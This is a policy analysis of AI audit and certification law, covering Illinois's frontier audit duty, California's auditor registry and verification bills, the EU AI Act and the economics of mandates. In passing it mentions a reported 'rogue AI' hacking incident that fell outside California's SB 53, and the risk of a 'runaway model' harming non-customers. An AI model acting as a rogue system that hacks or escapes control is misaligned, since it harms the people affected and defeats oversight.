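The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not explicitly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test models. An auditor relying only on documents could confirm that a safety committee approved a release, but might not learn that its members had ten minutes to read the test results. The auditor should secure the right to conduct interviews and tests in its contract.

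The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. These details should help readers distinguish a serious audit from a quick review of paperwork.

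Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally must describe and justify its redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. The developer must keep its own unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

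The Act's audit doesn't produce a certificate. The lead auditor signs a statement "certifying the results of the audit", but this only means that the auditor vouches for the report. The developer doesn't receive a mark or a status that can expire, and an unfavourable report doesn't take its models off the market. A developer could buy a certificate from the same firm, but it would still need to meet the Act's requirements for the audit and its publication.

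### Penalties and federal alternatives in Illinois

A developer that fails to have the audit done, fails to publish the report, or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for every later violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives members of the public no right to sue over violations.

The $1 million fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost about the same amount, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for one. Bad publicity and the larger fine for a repeat violation are probably stronger reasons.

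The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may appear well after the duty begins.

Illinois will also let developers comply by following federal rules, if the state finds those rules equivalent. The federal rules would have to require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. As of December 2026, no federal law requires such audits.

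### California regulates auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". SB 813 explicitly provides that nobody has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in the state.

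California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs "for compliance with state law".

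Under this definition, the ban doesn't cover every AI audit, although *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes it that way. Northgate probably doesn't need to register to test Harrow's agent against the Retail Agent Criteria, because those are private rules. If Northgate also checked whether Harrow's data controls met California's privacy law, that part of its work could well be a covered audit. A certifier with many Californian clients might register to be safe.

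Lawmakers also changed what a covered audit examines. An earlier version of SB 813 defined it as a check of whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final definition refers instead to a company's controls, which are closer to what accountants already audit. The California Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis of another earlier version, describes a second kind of covered audit, against an "advanced safety standard", which the enacted law does not include.

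To register under AB 1405, an auditor must list the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds and the standards it uses. It must also explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable. But AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's competence first, and the registry must include a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. Registration is therefore much weaker than accreditation. Its main benefit is that clients can see who is selling audits and anyone can report misconduct.

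Registered auditors must give the client a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the access they received. They also describe measures to fix each deficiency, where appropriate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification auditors to suggest solutions, so a firm that wants both a covered audit and a management-system certification would probably need separate assessments.

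The law also sets independence rules. An auditor can't assess its own work or have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such a relationship. People working on an audit can't discuss a job with the client during the audit. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have broken this rule if that assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

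An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The state can't deregister an auditor that never registered, and AB 1405 sets no specific penalty for unregistered auditors, so the state would probably have to use its general laws on unlawful business practices against them.

### What became of California's liability shield

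GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Senate gave the bill final approval on August 30, 2026, by 37 votes to none. The bill became Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, although commentary from that August describes it as having failed. The law does not include the part of the original proposal that mattered most to developers, a reward for holding a certificate.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's successive versions. The first concerned the records of occupational therapists. Lawmakers replaced that text with a plan for the attorney general to approve private organisations that would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defence to defeat a claim. A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The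 2026 versions dropped the presumption too.

Suppose Harrow's agent gives a customer's address to her violent former husband, who attacks her, and she sues Harrow. Under the first plan, Harrow could have used a certificate from an approved organisation to escape liability. Under the second, the court would have assumed that Harrow had been careful unless she proved otherwise, for example with emails in which Harrow's managers ignored earlier leaks. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Harrow can cite the audit in its defence, but she can argue that it was too narrow or out of date.

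A court could probably have considered such an audit without the new law, so this provision gives developers little extra protection. It may not help a company whose certifier used other criteria, though that company could still offer its certificate as ordinary evidence.

SB 813 has been reduced to a way for the state to recognise good assessors. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The agency has to consider an applicant's technical expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence.

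Designating an IVO would amount to state accreditation, because the agency would judge competence as well as keep a list. SB 813 sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. It requires the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, which could spare companies from paying for almost the same audit twice.

### Pilots, studies and federal bills

Connecticut has chosen to pilot up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). As the history of SB 813 illustrates, the legal weight of their certificates matters more than the number of IVOs, because a certificate that can defeat a lawsuit is far more useful to a developer than one that a court may only consider.

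Virginia is still studying the idea. The Transparency Coalition reports that HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, and that lawmakers could have a bill to consider in early 2027. DLA Piper, which cites SB 384, instead describes a study of whether an IVO system is feasible and what effects it would have, so the study could end without a licensing scheme. Until lawmakers act, developers in Virginia have no new duty to hire an assessor.

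Two members of Congress from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that the draft would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, and would require large frontier developers to hire them as auditors. Illinois also requires audits, but it has no government approval of auditors. The FRONTIER Act is another federal proposal. Neither proposal is law, so neither imposes any duties on developers in December 2026.

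### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published a timetable on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

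In this order, the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it would check. That could help if the auditor points out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own advice, which AB 1405 would forbid in a covered audit.

The timetable has no date for finishing an audit, so a company can keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. Desai's complaint that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments still matters, because the published commitment is only to hire an external auditor.

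The accord has no penalty for missing a date. Companies that miss one could still suffer politically, and a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face charges of deceiving the public, as TRUSTe did over its privacy seals. A developer covered by the Illinois law could use the same auditor for the accord and the law, but only if the auditor and its report met the state's requirements.

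### The EU AI Act requires some certificates

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems according to what they are for. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before putting one on the market, but often no outsider takes part. The type of system determines whether the provider needs a certificate from a notified body.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In seven of them, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, the provider assesses the system itself. If Harrow sold its hiring agent in the EU, the agent would fall under employment, so Harrow would have to check the agent's data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, then declare that the agent complied. Harrow's refund agent would normally not be high-risk.

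The eighth area is biometrics, which includes identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and recognising their emotions. The provider can assess such a system itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognised for the purpose) or common specifications that the Commission has adopted instead. If neither exists, or the provider does not fully apply them, a notified body must assess the system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace either kind of assessment.

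Under a separate rule, AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys is high-risk if EU product law already requires an outside assessment of the product and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component. The product's assessor then checks the AI requirements too. For example, software that analyses scans for signs of cancer would usually need assessment by a notified body under medical device law, so its maker wouldn't need a separate certificate under the AI Act.

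### How notified bodies work

A national authority designates a notified body after checking its competence and independence. The provider usually chooses which notified body to use and pays its fees, so the basic conflict of interest remains. But a notified body must be independent of both the provider and the provider's competitors, and it can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgment. The Illinois law has no rule about competitors.

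For a biometric system, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and, where relevant, get access to the training data. If all other reasonable means prove insufficient, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. This is a more explicit right than an Illinois auditor will have.

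The Act also makes it harder to shop for a lenient assessor. An applicant must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. Northgate, by contrast, must keep a refusal confidential. The EU rules don't stop a provider from applying first to a body with a reputation for leniency.

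General-purpose models have separate rules, which don't involve notified bodies. The developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the developer doesn't have to obtain a certificate.

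### The postponed EU dates

The 2026 amendments delayed most of the high-risk rules. The requirements for Annex III systems moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Before those dates, a company can buy an assessment to prepare for the Act, but the Act's certification duty doesn't apply.

A provider that skips a required assessment can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies. Authorities can also order a non-compliant system off the market, a power the Illinois law doesn't give them.

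The table covers the rules and promises with fixed dates, and leaves out the pilot, the study and the federal bills.

| Rule or agreement | Duty | Who is covered | Assessor | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit and published report; no certificate | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor that the developer chooses | From January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
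| California AB 1405 | Registration before offering covered AI audits | AI auditors | None; the state keeps the registry | From January 1, 2029 | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for IVOs; no duty to hire one | The state agency and auditors that want IVO status | The agency assesses applicants | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Suspension or loss of IVO status |
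| White House accord | Promise to hire an external auditor | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Not defined | By December 31, 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Conformity assessment; a certificate if the provider doesn't fully apply recognised standards or specifications | Providers of high-risk biometric systems | Notified body, or the provider if it fully applies them | From December 2, 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; removal from the market |
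| EU AI Act, other Annex III uses | Self-assessment; no certificate | Providers of systems for the other seven areas | The provider | From December 2, 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; removal from the market |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Assessment under the relevant product law | Makers of products that already need outside assessment | Usually a notified body | From August 2, 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; removal from the market |

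## When would legal mandates drive the market?

Harrow will buy a certificate if it expects to gain more than the cost, C. Without a law requiring certification, the gain is the sum of profit from contracts it would otherwise lose (W), savings on insurance (I) and the reduction in expected lawsuit losses (L).

A mandate adds the expected penalty for going without, which is the fine F times the chance p of having to pay it. If the authorities can take an uncertified product off the market, there is also the profit Harrow would lose that way, on average (M). Harrow now buys if

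W + I + L + pF + M > C

Suppose a certificate gives Harrow a 40% chance of winning one more customer worth $50,000 a year, saves it $3,000 on insurance and cuts its expected legal losses by $2,000. The total is $25,000, so Harrow won't pay $30,000 for the certificate. If a law then introduces a $100,000 fine for not having one, and Harrow thinks there is a 10% chance it would be fined, the total rises to $35,000 and Harrow buys the certificate.

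The law may raise W too, because a shop that never asked about certificates may refuse to deal with a supplier that is breaking the law. Harrow would then stand out only if it lacked a certificate.

A mandate creates new demand only among companies that wouldn't otherwise have bought certification. If customers already insist on a certificate, a mandate mostly affects the few companies that don't have one. A mandate drives the market when W + I + L is less than the cost of certification for most companies and the penalties make up the difference.

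### When the fine is too small

Illinois will require an audit rather than a certificate, but the same calculation applies. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that gains nothing else from an audit has a financial reason to buy one only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the audit's price.

| Cost of the audit | Chance of paying that makes a $1 million fine sufficient | Chance of paying that makes a $3 million fine sufficient |
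|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Above 30% | Above 10% |
| $600,000 | Above 60% | Above 20% |
| $1 million | Never | Above 33% |
| $3 million | Never | Never |

The first two costs are the two ends of the range Brundage and colleagues give for their lightest level of audit, and their second level starts at $1 million.

In Illinois, anyone can notice a missing report because the developer has to publish it. But the attorney general must still decide to sue, win the case and persuade the court to award the maximum fine, since the amount depends on how severe the violation is. Suppose there is a 40% chance of all this each year. A developer that skips a $1 million audit three years in a row saves $3 million and expects to pay $2.8 million in fines ($400,000, then $1.2 million twice). At 50%, it expects to pay $3.5 million, and it breaks even at about 43%.

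The fine also does little to improve the quality of audits. A developer facing a 50% chance of a $1 million fine will pay $300,000 for an audit that avoids it, but has no reason to pay $1 million for a more thorough audit if the cheaper one also satisfies the law.

The Illinois Act has one rule about market access. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, so a developer that files it on time can stay on the market even if it skips the audit.

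The EU's penalties are much larger, at least for large companies. In the example given earlier, an assessment at BSI's prices costs about €43,000 in the first year. A 0.3% chance of paying a possible €15 million fine is enough to justify that. For a small company with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €150,000. Even with BSI's small-company discount, the chance of paying that fine would have to exceed 24% to justify the assessment. Losing access to the market matters more to such a company. If it makes €400,000 a year in the EU, a 10% chance of losing a year's sales is an expected loss of €40,000, which is enough to justify the assessment even without a fine.

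### What a mandated market needs

The yearly spending that a mandate creates is roughly

N × s × e × P × J

where N is the number of companies or products the law covers, s is the share that must use an outside assessor, e is the share that obey, P is the average price, and J is the number of separate assessments each one needs because jurisdictions don't accept one another's results. If any of the first three is close to zero, there is hardly a market, however strict the law sounds.

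The EU AI Act covers many products, but in seven of its eight areas of high-risk use, providers assess their own systems, so s is zero there. In the eighth, biometrics, providers can avoid assessment by a notified body if they fully apply recognised standards, so a good set of standards could shrink the market for certificates. Certifiers can't fail a product without criteria, but once the criteria are clear, lawmakers may decide that companies can check themselves.

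The Illinois mandate has no self-assessment option, but it covers very few companies. Its audits would also be a poor basis for a certificate, because auditors will mostly judge each developer against that developer's own framework.

The spending formula also depends on someone being able to do the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), written when the bill passed, counted roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before 2028. About 13 months remain. A fixed date helps because audit firms can hire for work they know is coming. But few firms will train specialists to compete for a handful of clients, so a narrow mandate makes the shortage of expertise harder to fix.

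California has a similar problem even though it does not mandate audits. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

Enforcement needs money as well as legal powers. Illinois will divide the cost of administering its Act among large frontier developers, which should protect the work from budget cuts. If that cost were $2 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and eight developers split it equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, nearly as much as the cheapest audit.

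Unlike the other conditions, acceptance across borders would reduce certifiers' revenue. Without it, a vendor that needs the same assessment in five states pays for it five times. That can't last, because vendors would leave the smaller states or lobby against the law, and legislators will have trouble defending a law that makes vendors repeat the same test.

### How much demand would a mandate create?

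Nobody has a reliable count of high-risk AI deployments, so the figures below are assumptions that readers can replace with their own. Suppose eight companies meet the Illinois thresholds, and 1,000 products for high-risk uses such as hiring or lending have 200 customers each, for a total of 200,000 deployments. The product fee of $20,000 a year blends Northgate's $30,000 first assessment with its $15,000 renewals. A deployment check costs much less because the assessor can rely on earlier work on the product.

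| What the law covers | Assessments a year | Average fee | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 8 | $1 million | $8 million |
| Frontier developers, with deeper audits | 8 | $4 million | $32 million |
| Every high-risk product | 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Every high-risk deployment | 200,000 | $3,000 | $600 million |
| Every high-risk deployment, but 90% may self-assess | 20,000 | $3,000 | $60 million |

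These figures assume that everyone obeys. If only 60% do, each total falls by 40%.

A law covering only frontier AI would support a few specialist teams rather than an industry. If four firms split the $8 million equally, each would earn $2 million, less than half of what Northgate makes in a good year from products such as refund agents. Covering every high-risk product would bring in more clients but not vastly more revenue. Revenue would grow much more if the law required a separate check for each customer that uses a product.

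There is a decent argument for assessing each deployment, because a safe product can be badly set up. For example, an employer might switch off the human review that made a hiring tool acceptable. But $3,000 buys perhaps a day or two of an expert's time, which is enough to inspect permissions and read a sample of decisions but not to run serious adversarial tests.

The broad law would also face a shortage of assessors. If one assessor can check 80 deployments a year, checking 200,000 in a year would take 2,500 assessors. With only 300, the first round would take more than eight years. A legislature could start with the most dangerous uses or let certificates last longer, though either would reduce early demand.

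Copying the Illinois audit requirement in other states would bring in few additional developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. If those two states added audit requirements, they would reach the same companies. Spending would triple to $24 million if each state required a separate audit.

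### Which models a compute threshold catches

The number of companies under a frontier mandate depends on the threshold lawmakers set, and most base it on the computing power used in training. That approach has become harder to defend. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

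The Illinois threshold is also 10^26, and it counts the original training run plus later training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two counts therefore look comparable, and most of this year's Claude models would not be "frontier models" in Illinois.

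Anthropic may still have to be audited, because one model above the threshold is enough, even if the company never releases it. Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out some models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26, though this is an outsider's inference.

The Act leaves a gap in what the auditor examines, because the safety framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. If a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and an equally capable one with 9 × 10^25, the framework must cover the first and may leave out the second. The company must report a critical safety incident involving the first model, but the Act only encourages it to report one involving the second. A sensible company would apply one framework to both models, and a sensible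 auditor would ask why if it didn't, but the Act doesn't require either to do so.

A developer whose models all stay below the computing-power threshold is exempt from the audit duty. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will have an equally capable successor that takes 5 × 10^25 in 2028, when the duty begins. The definition also doesn't mention the computing power used to produce training data, or to train a large model whose answers then train a smaller one. Whether either counts toward the threshold is an open question, and developers near it will have lawyers working on the answer.

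At the same time, growing budgets push more models above the compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Illinois's audits cover companies rather than individual models, so more models from the same developer would add work to each audit but would not increase the number of audits.

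Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it keeps the list short but exempts more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes. Lowering it has drawbacks too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. Sacks puts this threshold about 100 times below the leading models, but if models under 10^26 FLOPs have advanced the frontier, the gap for those models is less than tenfold. The concern about small companies is fair, but a revenue threshold like Illinois's addresses it more directly.

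Computing power works better as a first filter than as a final test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use it to identify models for closer scrutiny, update the thresholds, and combine them with other measures. One possible addition is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a basis for common limits. Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a law that used loss alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. For an audit duty, results from standard tests of dangerous abilities would be a more natural second filter, though developers would then have a reason to make their models score badly.

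A law can also fail to cover an incident for reasons unrelated to computing power. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to what it describes as an OpenAI hack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks leaving such incidents out was a mistake. The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

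Laws based on use, like the EU's list of high-risk areas, avoid the measurement problem because they cover a hiring tool no matter how much its model cost to train. But they do little about a powerful model that its developer uses only internally, so they can't replace rules for frontier models.

### What happened in other markets

Supporters of mandates would most like to repeat the success of the statutory audit of American public companies, which sustains a large, profitable profession. But that profession existed before the law required audits. The economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926, eight years before the Securities Exchange Act. Investors and lenders had created most of the demand among large companies. The law made that demand permanent and extended it to companies that would rather not have paid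 for audits.

A later law shows that a mandate can be very profitable for auditors, but can lose much of its coverage if it costs far more than lawmakers expected. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to report on public companies' internal financial controls, and set up a public body to inspect the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission had expected the new work on controls to cost about $91,000 a company. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, mostly of large companies, the first-year average was about $4.4 million. Smaller companies complained for years, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from having auditors report on their controls.

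European medical devices are a closer and more worrying comparison for AI. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, and every notified body had to qualify again under them. The rules took effect in May 2021, a year late. When the European Commission asked for more time, it reported that manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022 and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Only 36 notified bodies had qualified. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they already used. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

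This mandate met nearly all the conditions. It covered thousands of companies, ruled out self-assessment for the riskier devices, had real penalties and applied across the whole EU. But the shortage of assessors was enough to disrupt the timetable. The law drove the market in the narrow sense that the notified bodies had plenty of customers, but those customers waited a long time for assessment. AI regulators would have less to start from, because the device rules replaced an older system that already had experienced assessors.

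Other marks spread without a general legal requirement. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011, and software companies pay for it mainly because business customers ask for it. Fire insurers relied on tests like UL's long before governments did. The US workplace safety agency now requires a recognised laboratory to approve many kinds of electrical equipment, but it set up its programme for recognising those laboratories in 1988, when UL had been testing for almost a century.

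AI product certificates are at an early point on the same path, with customers and a few insurers as the first buyers. This is a reason to let voluntary schemes train people and improve their criteria before a law makes one of them compulsory. Waiting works less well for frontier developers, because most of the people a stolen or runaway model would harm are not its customers and so cannot make certification a condition of purchase.

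### Private regulators with a public licence

Several proposals try to combine the two routes. In Hadfield's plan for "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. This guarantees demand, spares officials from writing technical rules that will be out of date in a year, and gives the regulators a reason to find cheaper ways to reach the same outcomes.

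The government has to notice when a private regulator is too soft. It can do this for common harms. If one regulator's clients leak personal data three times as often as another's, that regulator could lose its licence. But catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. A regulator whose clients together run a 1% yearly risk of disaster has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. For those risks, the government would have to inspect the regulator's methods, and would need its own expert staff to do so.

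Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary version in which developers who join a licensed private body get protection from some lawsuits. The protection raises L in the purchase decision instead of adding a fine. If a developer expects to lose $5 million a year in court and the protection removes 60% of that, it saves $3 million, well above the cost of a $1 million audit. This could work better than the Illinois fine, and the state would not have to sue anyone.

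But the scheme would create this incentive by taking claims away from people injured by AI. The shield is also most valuable to the developers that expect the most lawsuits, so the scheme could attract the wrong members, much as TRUSTe's privacy seal did. Ball's supporters can answer that a private body with high standards would turn such developers away, but it would have to refuse the applicants willing to pay it the most. California's legislators had reason to be careful when they removed the shield from SB 813.

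Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations, describes another voluntary plan in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. A state would set safety goals, the organisations would turn them into technical criteria, and companies that met the criteria would receive a "gold standard" seal. States could add protection from lawsuits as a further reward. Fathom expects the system to favour safer products whatever the exact incentive.

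The legal reward matters more than that. Without it, developers would decide much as they do today, except that the certifier would have a state licence. The licence might make buyers trust the seal more, which would raise W for a company like Harrow, but a frontier developer whose models already sell has less to gain. California will test this once it recognises its first verifiers under SB 813.

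### Is it too early?

The UK government's 2025 roadmap considers how to assure the quality of the firms and people who assess AI, not whether to certify AI products. People sometimes cite it as saying that AI certification is premature, but its argument is narrower. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, goes through the options.

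- **Professional certification or registration** would let assessors prove their skills, but AI is changing so fast that it is unclear what a qualification should cover. The government suggested that a regulated industry body and professional standard might be premature.
- **Process certification** would verify a particular service, such as a bias audit. It could bring quick consistency, but a similar approach in cybersecurity was slow and expensive enough to keep many firms out, and fixed rules may go out of date.
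- **Accreditation** would check whole organisations. It depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned two preparatory steps, a consortium to define the skills assessors need and £11 million in funding for new assurance methods. The consortium will also work on a voluntary code of ethics, Tech Monitor reports.

Europe's experience with medical devices supports this caution. If the UK had made registration compulsory in 2025, it might have shut out good assessors for lacking a qualification that nobody had designed yet. The best counterargument is the evidence dilemma described in *Trust but Verify*. Acting early can entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks, and developers hold much of the knowledge needed to write better rules. Audits can produce some of that knowledge even when the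 criteria are imperfect, as long as the reports describe what the auditors did and what they couldn't see.

The law can therefore reasonably require audits before it requires certificates. Regulators can still learn something from a weak audit if the auditor describes its limits honestly, but buyers will take even a weak certificate to mean that the product passed. The roadmap's caution is also less convincing for narrow questions that competent testers can already answer usefully, such as whether a refund agent obeys its spending limit.

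techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* adds that the market isn't waiting. According to this trade association, which leads the consortium's industry group, investors ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK represents companies that would sell assurance as well as ones that would buy it, and it gives no figures there. Frontier developers have volunteered for some scrutiny too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* repeats its plan to embed outside evaluators, who are to come from several organisations. A company can withdraw from such a plan whenever it becomes inconvenient, which is the main thing a mandate would change.

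### Fifty states and a lot of paper

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, fears that separate schemes will fragment the market. A vendor selling in 30 states could need 30 assessments of the same product. At $30,000 each, they would cost $900,000 in the first year, which a large company could afford but Harrow couldn't. Levi and colleagues also see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

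Others see the same laws as converging. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a common model for regulating frontier developers. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois has also reserved regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago can't add its own rules.

State rules for frontier developers have converged so far, and there is only one state audit to buy. Similar definitions don't guarantee that a second state would accept the first state's audit, though, and the Illinois provision on equivalent rules covers only federal ones. Fathom suggests that states recognise one another's standards, as they do with driving licences. This would answer most of the Alliance's objection. But if every state accepted every other state's certificates, vendors would go wherever certification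 was easiest, so the states would first have to agree on a minimum standard.

A deeper worry is that mandates produce only paperwork. A customer who chooses to pay for an assessment usually wants to learn from it, but a company that is required to pay wants the cheapest document that satisfies the law, and auditors who supply one will always find clients. This happened with Gujarat's pollution audits. In Illinois, a developer could write a vague framework, hire an auditor who spends three weeks reading documents, and publish a report that finds substantial compliance.

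Defenders of mandates can reply that even routine paperwork limits what a company can get away with. Once a developer has published a framework and an auditor has signed a report on it, a false statement is easier to prove, and an employee who knows it is false has a specific claim to dispute. This benefit is real, but modest compared with the safety that audits are claimed to provide.

The Gujarat trial also suggests that lawmakers can get more than paperwork from mandatory audits. If one audit in five were repeated, eight developers would need one or two re-checks a year. If a re-check costs half as much as a $1 million audit, the total would average $800,000 a year, or $100,000 per developer. Illinois already plans to charge developers for running the Act. To add re-checks, it would need to amend the law and find a second team that doesn't hope to be hired by the companies it is checking.
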